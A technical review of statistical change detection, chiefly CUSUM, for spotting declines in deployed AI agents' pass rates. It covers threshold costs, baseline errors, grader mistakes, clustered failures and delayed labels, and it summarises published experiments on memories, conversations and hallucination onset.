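### A fair comparison with a daily cut-off

CUSUM easily outperforms a daily alert with a badly chosen cut-off, such as an agent pass rate below 80%, but a well-chosen cut-off is harder to beat.

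CUSUM does slightly better than a daily alert in this comparison. At 100 runs a day, an alert at 16 or more failures catches the rise in failure rate from 10% to 20% on 87% of days. If the agent gets worse at the start of a day, the average delay is about 1.15 days, against 0.9 days for CUSUM at $h = 5$. The daily alert raises a false alarm every 25 days on average, against every 39 days for CUSUM. Raising the cut-off to 17 failures lengthens the average time between false alarms to about 49 days, but it also lengthens the delay to 1.24 days.

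The daily count can also raise its alarm as soon as the sixteenth failure occurs. For this decline, that reduces its average delay to about 90 runs, the same as CUSUM's, though the count still raises more false alarms. Mousavi and Reynolds examined this kind of early stopping for a count of failures in each 100 items, where the items were slightly correlated and the baseline failure rate was 1%. When the rate rose to 10%, early stopping cut the delay from 96 items to 57, against 51 for a CUSUM with about the same time to false alarm. When the rate rose only to 3%, early stopping cut the delay only from 537 items to 513, while CUSUM took 353.

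CUSUM has a larger advantage when there are few runs each day. At 20 runs a day, an alert at 6 or more failures in a day raises a false alarm about every 89 days and takes about 5 days to catch the rise to 20%. CUSUM at $h = 5$ raises one every 194 days and takes 4.5 days. A day with 20 runs contains little evidence, so carrying evidence over from previous days helps.

*Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data* (Neuburger, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern across several kinds of chart, each set to give roughly one false alarm per 10,000 patients. When a complication rate rose from 1% to 3%, a chart of counts per 200 patients took 600 patients to detect the change, an EWMA took 350 and CUSUM took 320. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the reported delays were 200, 170 and 70 patients. The CUSUM figure of 70 looks too low, since the formulas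 above give about 110 at that false-alarm rate, but even 110 is well below the other two.

Ease of interpretation matters as well as speed. Staff can understand "16 failures yesterday" immediately, while a CUSUM score of 5.2 needs explaining. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* found period charts and EWMAs easier to interpret than CUSUM and preferred an EWMA for giving feedback to doctors. A team with hundreds of runs a day that mainly worries about large declines could reasonably use a daily count. For a team that has few runs or wants to catch smaller declines, CUSUM is worth the extra explanation. That team can also plot the daily pass rate next to the score, so staff have something familiar to look at when an alarm comes.

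### Setting thresholds by cost

The table shows which combinations of false alarms and delay are possible. To choose among them, a team needs to estimate what each one costs. Let $F$ be the cost of responding to a false alarm, $c$ the extra harm caused by each run of delay after a real decline, and $N$ the average number of runs between real declines. The average cost per run is then roughly

$$\frac{F}{T(h)} + \frac{c\,D(h)}{N}.$$

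The first term falls as the threshold rises and the second term grows. For the example, the total is lowest near

$$h \approx \ln\left(0.0016 \times \frac{F N}{c}\right).$$

Suppose each failed run costs a company \$20 and a real decline happens once every 10,000 runs. A rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% adds one failure in every ten runs, so each run of delay in detecting it costs \$2. If the response is a re-evaluation that costs \$20 in test runs, the best threshold is about 5, and the detector takes about 90 runs to catch the decline. If the response is suspension, and a false suspension costs \$2,000 because people have to do the agent's work, the best threshold is about 9.7, and detection takes about 196 runs.

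A rough estimate of the cost of a false alarm is usually good enough, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of that cost. Doubling the estimate raises the threshold by only 0.7 and adds about 16 runs to the delay. For a response that costs 100 times as much, the threshold is only 4.6 higher and the delay is about 100 runs longer.

A costly response may not need a high threshold if delay is also costly. If each failure were a mistaken payment that cost the company \$2,000, the best threshold for suspension would also be about 5. Re-evaluation doesn't stop the failures by itself, so if its results usually take a day, the team should include that day in the delay.

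A team can use one score with several thresholds, such as 5 to start a re-evaluation and 9.7 to suspend the agent. If the failure rate rises to 20%, the score takes about 100 more runs to climb from the lower threshold to the higher one, which leaves time for the re-evaluation to show whether the alarm is real. If the failure rate jumps to 50%, the same climb takes about 16 runs, so suspension follows quickly.

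Existing advice follows similar reasoning, though usually without a cost calculation. Neuburger and colleagues consider one false alarm per 10,000 patients suitable for public monitoring of outcomes such as deaths. They accept more frequent false alarms in a hospital's internal checks, where false alarms do less damage. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Continuous Production Eval*, proposes two levels of alert for language-model services. The first pages an engineer at once if more than 2% of the week's permitted failures occur within half an hour. The second opens a ticket for the morning if the decline is slower. The post gives no evidence for its numbers, which would need adjusting for each service.

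### Restarting after an alarm

After an alarm, the team must decide whether to restart the score from zero. In a factory, an inspector could stop production, reset the machine and restart the score. Restarting also makes sense for an agent if the team has repaired it and confirmed the repair, or if an investigation has shown that the alarm was false. If the team kept the old score in these cases, it would stay near the threshold, and one or two ordinary failures could trigger another alarm.

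If the team isn't sure that a repair worked, it can restart the score at half the threshold. Gandy and Lau trace this option to a 1982 proposal by Lucas and Crosier. For the whole-number rule, the score restarts at 21 points instead of zero. If the agent is still failing 20% of the time, the next alarm comes after about 56 runs on average instead of 90. If the repair worked, the average time to a false alarm falls only from 3,830 runs to about 3,600, because the score will probably return to zero before it reaches the threshold of 42.

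If the agent has to keep working while the team investigates, resetting the score after every alarm would produce a series of separate alarms without showing when the problem ended. It would also prevent the score from reaching a higher threshold for suspension. Gandy and Lau recommend letting the score continue and treating the alarm as open while the score is above the threshold. They also cap the score, because a very high score can take a long time to fall after the problem is fixed.

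They illustrate this with a simulated stream that goes bad at step 20 and recovers at step 60. With a threshold of 5 and a ceiling of 10, the alarm stayed on from step 33 to step 66; without the ceiling, it stayed on until step 86. Resetting the score after each alarm produced four alarms, at steps 33, 37, 49 and 56, and gave no sign of the recovery. If a team uses a second threshold for suspension, the ceiling must be at least as high as that threshold.

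A suspended agent produces no live runs, so its score can't fall. The team has to re-evaluate the agent to decide whether to reinstate it, and shouldn't add those test results to the live score. An agent that passes 99% of a fixed test suite may pass only 90% of live requests, so adding a batch of easy tests would push the score towards zero even if the problem remained.

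## When agent data break the assumptions

The false-alarm and delay figures so far assume that the team knows the baseline, that the decline matches the design rate, and that runs are independent, equally difficult, and marked correctly and promptly. Data from a working agent rarely meet all these conditions. The calculations below change one condition at a time and keep the same detector, with steps set for a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% and a threshold of 5.

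### An inaccurate baseline

Suppose the team sets $p_0$ at 10%, but the agent has always failed 12% of the time. The average step rises from −0.037 to −0.020, and the time to false alarm falls from about 3,900 runs to about 960. At 100 runs a day, the team gets a false alarm roughly every ten days.

A pass rate estimated from 250 runs can easily be off by two percentage points. Even with 3,600 runs, the standard error is half a point, and an error of that size would cut the time to a false alarm to about 2,600 runs.

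A team that can't wait for so many runs can choose a threshold that would still be acceptable if the true rate were 12%. A threshold of about 7.3 gives 3,900 runs before a false alarm at that rate. However, detecting a rise to 20% then takes about 141 runs instead of 90.

Setting the baseline failure rate too high delays detection instead. If the agent's true failure rate is 8%, false alarms come only once in about 27,000 runs, but a doubling to 16% takes about 195 runs to detect. A detector set to the correct rates, with a false alarm every 3,900 runs, would detect the doubling in about 110. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, run a second CUSUM to detect improvement, partly to catch this error. When it raises an alarm, they advise re-estimating the failure rate.

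They also show how to check whether an alarm depends on luck in the baseline data. They drew 1,000 samples at random, with replacement, from their 2,218 baseline operations, then re-estimated the risks and recalculated the charts for each sample. A team monitoring an agent can do the same with its baseline runs. If the alarm disappears in many of the recalculated charts, the team should measure the baseline better before it does anything drastic.

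### Small and gradual declines

A rise in the failure rate from 10% to 13% takes about 570 runs to detect, because the CUSUM's average step is still negative at 13%.

Raising the threshold adds an especially long delay in this situation. Going from 5 to 8 increases the delay from about 570 runs to 2,240, while the delay for a rise to 20% grows only from 90 to 158. Zhou and colleagues proved the general result that when the average step after a change is negative, the delay grows as a power of the time to false alarm instead of its logarithm.

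A lower design rate helps a little. With $p_1$ at 15% and the threshold at about 3.9, the time to false alarm stays near 3,900 runs. The detector catches a rise in the failure rate to 13% in about 470 runs, which is 100 runs sooner than with the higher design rate, and a rise to 20% in about 99 runs, which is nine runs later. Zhou and colleagues also recommend tuning to the lower end of the plausible range when the new failure rate is uncertain.

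Tuning has a limited effect, however. Even a detector designed for exactly 13% takes about 450 runs to signal. In *Debate*, Steiner and Woodall (2016) simulated a rise in the surgical death rate from 10% to 12.5%. One hundred patients after the change, 12% of charts designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death were above their limit. Designing the charts for 12.5% would have raised that share only to 15%. A team that needs to catch small declines quickly has to grade more runs each day. At 1,000 a day, 470 runs take about half a day.

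Gradual drift also begins with small declines that a CUSUM is slow to detect. If failures rise steadily from 10% to 20% over 1,000 runs, the CUSUM's average step stays negative for about the first 450 runs. By then the agent has produced only about ten more failures than usual, so a slow alarm does little harm at this stage. The greater danger is a baseline that follows the agent's pass rate down, as the running average in the Page-Hinkley test does. Steiner and colleagues note that constantly updating the baseline helps if the first estimate was poor but can hide small, gradual changes. It is safer to freeze the baseline and change it only by a deliberate decision.

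### A changing mix of tasks

Suppose an agent passes 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of its tasks are easy, its pass rate is 90%. If that share drops to 50%, the pass rate falls to 82.5% even though the agent hasn't changed. The detector will raise an alarm after about 138 runs on average.

Steiner and colleagues developed the risk-adjusted CUSUM to solve this problem in heart surgery, where some patients are far more likely to die than others. It gives every case its own baseline, $p_t$, the normal failure rate for a case of that kind. The design rate then has to vary too, so they define the decline to be detected by its effect on the odds of failure, which are the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing. If $R$ is the factor by which the odds rise, the step is

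$$x_t = \begin{cases} \ln\big(R/(1-p_t+Rp_t)\big) & \text{if the run fails} \\ \ln\big(1/(1-p_t+Rp_t)\big) & \text{if it passes.} \end{cases}$$

A rise from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, so setting $R$ to 2.25 keeps the same steps for a task with a 10% baseline but gives easy and hard tasks different ones.

| Task | Normal failure rate | A failure adds | A pass subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
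| Easy | 5% | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Hard | 30% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

A failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of a decline than a failure on a hard one, and a pass on a hard task is stronger evidence against a decline than a pass on an easy one. While the agent is unchanged, the average change in the score is negative for both kinds of task, so no mix can push the score steadily upwards. At a threshold of 5, the time to a false alarm is about 4,600 runs with the original mix and 3,000 with the harder one. If the odds of failure rise by a factor of 2.25, detection takes about 110 runs with the original mix.

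A simpler adjustment adds up actual failures minus expected failures, so a failure adds $1-p_t$ and a pass subtracts $p_t$. Steiner and colleagues compared this with the likelihood version on their surgical data, with both set to give a false alarm every 9,600 patients. When the odds of death doubled, the likelihood version took 215 patients to raise an alarm and the simpler one took 485.

Estimating $p_t$ is the hard part. For a fixed suite, the team can use each task's past results if it has run the task often enough. For a live sample, it can fit a statistical model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts failure from the kind of request, its length and the tools it needs. The model should use only facts available before the agent starts. The number of steps the agent takes is a bad predictor because an agent that has got worse may take more steps, and the model would then treat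 its tasks as harder.

Subjective difficulty ratings carry a similar risk. Steiner and colleagues point out that a surgeon who overstates the risk of each case will always appear to do better than predicted. If the agent's own model rates task difficulty, an update could lower the pass rate and raise the ratings at the same time, hiding the decline.

No risk model includes everything, so they want someone independent to examine the failures behind each alarm. For an agent, that check may uncover a new kind of request with no history. The unadjusted score is also worth keeping, because users still experience a 17.5% failure rate after the move to harder tasks, even if the agent isn't the cause. An alarm on the unadjusted score alone suggests that the requests have changed.

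### Errors by the grader

Suppose the grader mislabels 10% of passing runs and 10% of failing runs. A true failure rate of 10% then appears as 18%, with 9 points from real failures and 9 from good runs marked as failures. A true rate of 20% appears as 26%. The rise to detect shrinks from ten points to eight, and chance variation is larger at the higher rates. If the team sets $p_0$ and $p_1$ to 18% and 26% and keeps the threshold at 5, the delay grows from 90 runs to about 204, but false alarms also become rarer. Lowering the threshold to restore the rate of one false alarm per 3,900 runs reduces the delay to about 170 runs.

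Wrongly failing good runs delays detection more than wrongly passing bad ones. A grader that wrongly fails 10% of good runs but catches every real failure raises the delay to about 148 runs, while one that wrongly passes 10% of real failures but makes no other mistakes raises it to about 99. Good runs are far more numerous, so errors on them add more noise. A grading program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format is therefore worth fixing first.

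The team must measure the baseline with the same grader it uses for monitoring. If human graders failed 10% of runs before release and the automatic grader then fails 18% of runs of the same quality, the original detector will raise an alarm after about 125 runs.

People can audit the grader by re-marking a random sample of the runs it graded. The sample has to include passes as well as failures, since reviewers who see only failures will never find a bad run that the grader passed. To detect changes in the grader, the team can run a second CUSUM on disagreements between the grader and the reviewers. If the disagreement rate rises from its normal 10% to 20%, the usual detector needs about 90 audited runs to signal the change, which takes four or five days at 20 audits a day.

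Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use audits to correct the failure rate itself. Suppose an automatic grader fails 26% of 900 runs. Reviewers mark another 100 runs and fail 19% of them, while the grader fails 25% of the same 100. The grader is therefore too strict by about six points, and the corrected failure rate is 26% − 6% = 20%. The general formula is

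$$\hat{q} = \eta\,\bar{g}_{900} + \bar{y}_{100} - \eta\,\bar{g}_{100},$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the share of runs that the grader fails, $\bar{y}$ is the share that the reviewers fail, and $\eta$ is the weight given to the grader. The two grader terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, provided the reviewers are right and their sample is random.

The weight $\eta$ affects only the precision of the estimate. If the true failure rate is 20% and the grader is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewers' 100 marks alone give a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Adding the grader with $\eta = 1$ reduces this to 3.4 points, and the best weight, about 0.6, reduces it to 2.9. Matching that precision without the grader would take about 190 human marks, so in this case the reviewers still have to do about half the marking they would need to do without the 900 machine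 marks.

Zhang and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the corrected failure rate exceeds an upper bound on the baseline by more than a chosen tolerance. The team can cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm at a level such as 5%, however often it checks. This is a stronger guarantee than an average time to false alarm.

However, the method monitors the average failure rate since launch, so a good history delays the alarm. Consider an agent that fails 10% of the time for 10,000 runs and then 20% of the time. With a tolerance of three percentage points, the average does not exceed 13% until about 4,300 runs after the change, even if every run is graded correctly and the method adds no margin for uncertainty. CUSUM avoids this kind of delay because its statistic cannot fall below zero.

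*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, from the documentation of glide, a software library that implements the method, describes two simulations. In the first, a judge checks 100 conversations a week for invented facts, and people review 20 of them. The true rate stays at 28%, below the limit of 30%. Computing a new confidence interval each week gives false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the prediction-powered monitor gives none. In the second, the rate starts to climb after week 15 and passes the limit in week 18, but the monitor doesn't raise an alarm until week 38, when the rate is about 55%. Its settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would delay the alarm further.

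The method therefore suits a team that has promised to keep an average below some limit. A CUSUM on the grader's marks, with regular audits, is likely to detect a sudden decline after a long good period faster. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) extends the correction to change detection and varies each run's chance of human review so that reviewers spend their time where it is most useful.

### Failures that come in clusters

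An agent's failures often share a cause. Xie argues that interactions with a language model form a dependent process, because earlier prompts, tool results and user feedback affect later interactions. CUSUM multiplies the likelihood ratios of separate runs, which overstates the evidence when those runs fail for the same reason.

An outage is the simplest case. At 100 runs spread evenly over a day, a two-hour outage affects about eight runs. If all eight fail, the score rises by 5.5, enough to trigger an alarm even if it started at zero. One such outage a month raises the overall failure rate only from 10% to about 10.2%, but it cuts the time to false alarm from 3,900 runs to about 1,700.

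Repeated tasks can cause even more false alarms. Suppose a suite runs each task five times in a row and, in the extreme case, all five attempts always have the same result. Failures then arrive in blocks of five, and two failed tasks close together are enough to trigger an alarm. The time to false alarm drops to about 190 runs, although the failure rate is still 10%.

Batching deals with both problems by counting related failures together. When repeated attempts at a task always agree, the team can enter one result per task. The time to false alarm returns to 3,900, now counted in tasks. The delay becomes 90 tasks, or 450 runs, because the repeated attempts added no evidence. To handle outages, the team can count at most one failure per hour for each error message. A two-hour outage then adds about 1.4 to the score, but a fault that makes every run fail still triggers an alarm in about eight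 hours.

Daily cycles need different treatment. If an agent fails 15% of the time during office hours and 5% at night, the score tends to rise slightly during the day and fall at night. The team can include the hour of day in the risk model or update the score once a day, so each batch covers a full cycle.

Daily counts also show how much clustering remains. If the number of failures on normal days has a standard deviation of 5, instead of the 3 expected from independent runs, the variance is about 2.8 times as large as expected. As a rough correction, the team can divide each day's change in the score by 2.8 and lower the threshold to about 4. This keeps the time to false alarm near 3,900 runs, but the delay in detecting a rise in the failure rate to 20% roughly doubles, to about 190 runs.

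With enough data, simulating the threshold from whole days of past runs is better than this correction. The team should remove days with a known lasting fault from the record but keep ordinary bad days. Removing every day with many failures would make the record less variable than normal service, and the threshold would be too low.

### E-detectors and their cost

A team without a long record of steady performance can use a detector whose guarantee needs weaker assumptions. The guarantee in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) requires only that, until the change, each run's chance of failing, given everything that happened before it, is at most $p_0$. The chance can vary from run to run within that limit, and runs need not be independent.

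The detector they recommend for this situation is close to CUSUM. It keeps a score $M$ that starts at zero and follows

$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1),$$

where $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio, 2 for a failure and 0.889 for a pass in the example. The program raises an alarm when $M$ reaches the required time to false alarm, such as 3,900.

As long as the chance of failing is at most 10%, $L_t$ averages at most 1, so $M$ grows by an average of at most 1 per run. $M$ therefore takes an average of at least 3,900 runs to reach 3,900. The team can set this threshold without simulation or past data.

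Raising CUSUM's threshold from 5 to about 8.3, the logarithm of 3,900, gives it the same guarantee but increases the delay in detecting a rise to 20% from 90 runs to about 164. Shin and colleagues' score reaches the same limit sooner because it adds up the evidence from all possible starting points, while CUSUM keeps only the largest value. In the example, the score takes roughly 105 runs, a modest increase over 90 for a guarantee that does not depend on a simulation.

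The method also works when the design rate is unknown. The program keeps a separate score for each of many possible rates and raises an alarm when their weighted average reaches the limit. Shin and colleagues tested this on a simulated change from 50% to 60%, with a target of 500 runs to a false alarm. The worst average delay was about 91 runs for a CUSUM given the new rate and about 124 for a detector that estimated it from the data. The e-detectors, which were given only a range of 51% to 99% for the new rate, fell in between.

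Agent runs often violate even the weaker assumption. During an outage, a run that follows several failures has a far higher than 10% chance of failing, as does a repeated task that has just failed. The guarantee then holds only if the team batches the runs or raises $p_0$ to cover the worst normal conditions, and raising $p_0$ slows detection. If the agent normally fails 15% of the time in office hours, $p_0$ must be 15%, and a rise to a steady 20% takes about 340 runs to detect. Using a separate $p_0$ for each hour or type of task avoids most of this delay, because the proof works run by run.

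### Grades that arrive late

Some outcomes take days to appear. A customer may have a week to dispute a refund, so the team learns of a failure when the complaint arrives but can confirm a pass only after seven days. If the program enters each result as soon as it is known, the first day of monitoring may bring ten failures and no passes. The score would reach 6.9 and raise a false alarm, even if the agent's failure rate is still the normal 10%.

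Growth in traffic causes a similar error later. Suppose the number of runs doubles from 100 to 200 a day and complaints arrive on the day of the run. The next day's results include 20 new failures but only the 90 passes from a week earlier, so the failure rate appears to be 18%.

Holding every result until its week is over and then entering the runs in their original order removes the bias, but it adds 700 runs to the delay, so a rise to 20% takes nearly eight days to detect instead of one. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) with a monitor that handles delayed labels, but no statistical method can use outcomes that don't exist yet.

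An immediate but imperfect grade is often more useful for the first alarm. The automatic grader that is wrong 10% of the time detects the same decline in about 170 runs, or less than two days. A team can use its grades to start a re-evaluation and wait for the customers' outcomes before taking a more drastic step, unless the failures are too harmful to continue for a week.

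## Experiments on detecting known changes

Researchers who change a system themselves know when the change happened, so they can count any earlier alarm as false and measure the delay of any later one. Ideally, they would grade each run of a working agent, switch its model or a tool partway through, and repeat this many times. No published experiment appears to do all of this. Researchers have instead tested detectors on agent memories, long conversations, simulated groups of agents and single answers. In some of these experiments a real model made the errors, and in others a program generated them.

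### Memories that go out of date

Zhou and colleagues came closest to a true pass/fail agent stream. In their main experiment, language models answered questions that took two to four lookups in a database of facts. A memory stored the results so that the model could skip the lookups next time. The researchers then edited facts in the database, which made some of the stored results produce wrong answers. These errors came from real models, although the edits were artificial. The researchers recorded the models' answers and replayed them as streams of 200,000 queries, grading a random 10% of memory uses against the database.

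Across five small open models, 156 memories went out of date. A CUSUM tuned to each memory's failure rates took 67 uses on average to detect this, or about seven graded results. Two vote counters, which copied the rules of existing agent-memory systems, took about 4,000 uses. When the streams ended, about half of the outdated memories were still in use under the counters, compared with 2% under CUSUM.

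Part of this sixty-fold difference arises because the counters are slow to discard any memory, good or bad. When Zhou and colleagues compared detectors at equal false-alarm rates, a counter that weighted failures and successes equally needed 3.7 to 6.1 times as many uses as CUSUM to detect the change. The declines were also very large, with the average failure rate rising from 4% to 24% before the edits, depending on the model, to between 75% and 90% afterwards. For 217 memories that became only partly outdated, the equal-weight counter needed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best weighting tested.

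Real changes in facts were harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues also built a timeline of how facts changed between 1992 and 2016, using the dates attached to them in Wikidata, a public database. In a typical year, only about 3% of the answers behind a memory changed. CUSUM left 37% of the outdated memories in service at the end, compared with 84% for the counters.

A third test resembled a tool update. The memories were working programs for 521 coding tasks, and the researchers re-enacted changes to Python functions without notifying the detector. Most of the affected programs had never failed before, so even one failure was strong evidence of a change. At equal false-alarm rates, CUSUM allowed about one-tenth as many uses of outdated programs as the best fixed weighting did. One failure would be weaker evidence of a change in an agent that normally fails 10% of its runs.

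### Five detectors on 100-turn conversations

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) compared the broadest set of detectors, but on much shorter streams. It tested CUSUM, Page-Hinkley, EWMA, ADWIN and DDM on conversations of 100 turns. DDM compares the current error rate with the lowest rate so far (*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, 2026).

On each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question, such as how many crates the warehouse now held. A program computed the correct answer, so every turn was marked pass or fail. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, all much weaker than today's leading models, each had 30 conversations. The difficulty stayed constant in 12 and changed at set turns in the other 18.

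Şenol ran every conversation in two versions. In one, the model saw the full transcript, including its own earlier answers. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions never got harder, so the decline came from the models rather than the experimental schedule. In the other version, a program replaced the transcript with a correct summary of the current state. Average accuracy after turn 20 was then 65% to 71% and followed the scheduled changes in difficulty.

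The detectors monitored accuracy and five other measures of quality. Three of those don't need an answer key: consistency (whether repeated answers agree), coherence (whether consecutive reasoning steps contradict each other) and stability (how similar repeated explanations are). Şenol set each threshold using only unchanged conversations, choosing the most sensitive value that raised an alarm in at most 5% of them. An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of a scheduled change.

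No combination of detector and measure gave a reliable early warning across models. With full transcripts, the unchanged conversations also collapsed, so they could not serve as a baseline. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that met the 5% limit. On the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

The measures that need no answer key changed little as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%. Coherence slipped only from 0.54 to 0.47, and stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but mostly after accuracy had already collapsed. A model that has the wrong number of crates in its transcript can reason from it without contradiction and give the same wrong answer every time. A better detector can't fix this, because the measures miss the failure. A team that can't check its agent's answers therefore can't assume that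 consistency is a safe replacement for grades.

The conversations with correct summaries were a better test of the detectors, since only the scheduled changes remained. Şenol developed the rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them without adjustment to Llama and Gemma. CUSUM on average accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A simple cut-off on coherence caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 of 12 unchanged conversations for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma. For Llama, the cut-off raised alarms in 61% of changed conversations and 50% of unchanged ones, so an alarm was little evidence of a change.

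ADWIN never raised an alarm. Şenol traced this to a programming error that left a variance term out of the test, but correcting it didn't change the conclusions. Such an error would be easy to miss in production, because a detector that can't raise an alarm looks the same as a working one when there is no change to detect.

Detectors can also fail to fire because the data don't suit them. *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a paper on forecasting the load on cloud computers, fed forecast errors to ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley. The errors were continuous, whereas DDM, for example, is designed for right-or-wrong marks. Page-Hinkley fired once in each of four drift scenarios, and the other two did no better than having no detector. Updating the forecasting model every eight steps worked better than all three. Pass/fail marks avoid this mismatch, but a team that monitors a judge's numerical scores should first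 feed the detector an artificial decline and check that it fires.

### What averaging over a window costs

Şenol's main detectors used the average of the latest 20 turns instead of the individual marks. The program needed 20 turns to form the first average and then ignored the first 20 averages, so no alarm was possible before turn 40. In two of the three schedules, the first change came at turn 34.

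Averaging causes delay even after this start-up period. Ten turns after a sudden decline, half of the results in the average still come from before it. Each result also counts in 20 consecutive averages, so CUSUM adds up a chance cluster of failures repeatedly. The team then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms.

In a later analysis, Şenol ran CUSUM on the individual values, with a baseline from the first 30 turns. On artificial streams with a change at turn 31, it detected a drop of 0.3 by turn 33 in 45% of cases and a drop of 0.5 in nearly all. The windowed version detected none. The streams were presumably less noisy than pass/fail results, since three pass/fail results can't distinguish two failure rates that reliably.

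In the real conversations with correct summaries, the unwindowed CUSUM on accuracy caught 13 of 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini and raised no false alarms. With the same thresholds, it caught 14 of 18 for Llama and 15 of 18 for Gemma, far more than the windowed version. But it also raised false alarms in 3 of Llama's 12 unchanged conversations, so some of the gain may reflect a more sensitive setting. On coherence, it caught only 5 to 8 changes per model, usually later than on accuracy.

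For an agent, it is better to run CUSUM directly on the marks than on a moving average. The team can still plot the moving average for people to look at.

### How much a short stream can reveal

Even a well-built detector has little to work with in 100 turns. Şenol calculated the smallest drop in accuracy that an average of $n$ independent results can reveal with 80% probability, if the chance of a false alarm is 5%:

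$$\delta = \frac{1.645\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $a_0$ is the accuracy before the change and $a_1 = a_0 - \delta$ is the accuracy after it. If accuracy starts at 80%, an average of 20 results can reveal a drop of about 24 percentage points. That applies to a single check. If the monitor checks every turn from 34 to 100 and divides the 5% among those checks, the smallest drop is about 38 points.

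The detectors did worse than this in simulation. They caught 80% of changes within 33 turns only when accuracy fell by about 50 points, while the real changes in difficulty lowered it by 10 to 30 points.

A CUSUM on individual marks could do better if the team knew the failure rates before and after the change, but not by enough to catch the smaller drops in pass rate. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in 100 runs, the formulas behind the earlier threshold table give a delay of about 40 runs when the failure rate rises from 20% to 40%, and about 22 runs when it rises from 20% to 50%. A limit of 33 turns is therefore too short for the rise to 40% but reasonable for the rise to 50%.

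Combining conversations helps much more than changing detectors. In Şenol's simulations, pooling six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable drop from about 50 points to 20, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. In the real data, CUSUM on groups of six conversations detected the changes in all three schedules for both Llama and Gemma. It raised a false alarm in one of Gemma's two unchanged groups and in neither of Llama's. Two groups are far too few to measure the false-alarm rate, since even zero alarms would be compatible with a true rate as high as 78%.

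An agent that completes 100 separate tasks a day produces pooled data without extra effort. It also keeps producing data after the first 100 runs, so a detector that misses a lasting decline one day can still detect it the next.

### When normal behaviour changes

The baseline in all of these experiments was meant to stay fixed. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies agents whose normal behaviour keeps changing as they learn. Its simulation used five agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini and kept a memory of answers. The agents questioned each other about 50 facts, of which 40 were permanent and 10 changed at random over time, as the weather does. Agents that didn't update their memories soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing facts, no better than chance. Agents that did stayed well above that level.

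Helm and colleagues measured how much the agents' answers, rather than their accuracy, differed from one step to another, and reduced this to one number per step. A Shewhart chart with limits fixed using steps 100 to 300 later raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. A chart that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps raised few alarms.

Helm and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a constantly updated baseline can hide a gradual decline. They also proved that it eventually hides a sudden one, because once a lasting shift fills the whole window, their chart raises alarms no more often than before the shift. They argue that CUSUM has the same weakness when its baseline moves, though they did not test this.

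Suppose a pass/fail CUSUM uses the average of the latest 200 runs as its baseline and always looks for a 2.25-fold rise in the odds of failure. If the failure rate jumps from 10% to 20%, the baseline reaches 14% after about 80 runs, and the score's average step turns negative. By then the score has risen by only about 1.8 on average, against a threshold of 5, so the detector could miss the decline. With a fixed baseline, it takes 90 runs on average to detect the decline.

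Helm and colleagues' measure changes whenever answers change, for better or worse. A pass rate can avoid this, because an agent that learns the new correct answer should still pass unless the answer key is out of date. For a fixed suite that includes changing facts, the team should therefore update the answer key and keep the baseline fixed.

### Monitoring within one answer

A monitor can also look for a change within a single answer, to catch a hallucination (false or unsupported text) while the model is still writing it. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treated the first hallucinated token as the moment of change. The test data contained 2,700 answers from language models. Human annotators had marked hallucinations in 943 of them, so the changes were real errors with known starting points.

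The detectors received 33 measurements for each token, including probabilities from the model that wrote the answer. Itkin set the thresholds so that false alarms were an average of 100 correct tokens apart. A CUSUM that assumed each measurement had a Gaussian distribution took about 41 tokens to detect a hallucination. The assumption was wrong, so the CUSUM's score accumulated noise. The other detectors learned from labelled examples.

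| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, each token separately | 30.8 | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, each token separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens, so Itkin regards the last two detectors as learned versions of CUSUM. Their delays are 11 to 13 tokens for the hallucinations they catch, but the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens if each missed hallucination adds all the tokens left in the answer. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even a typical successful alarm came around the end of the passage. The answers averaged about 120 tokens, so these settings allow more than one false alarm per correct answer.

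These figures don't show how quickly a CUSUM will detect a fall in an agent's pass rate. Graded runs keep arriving, so a lasting decline keeps adding evidence, whereas a token stream ends with the answer. The Gaussian problem doesn't carry over either, because a pass/fail mark has only two values and a single probability describes it. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that statisticians have developed CUSUM procedures for many other distributions.

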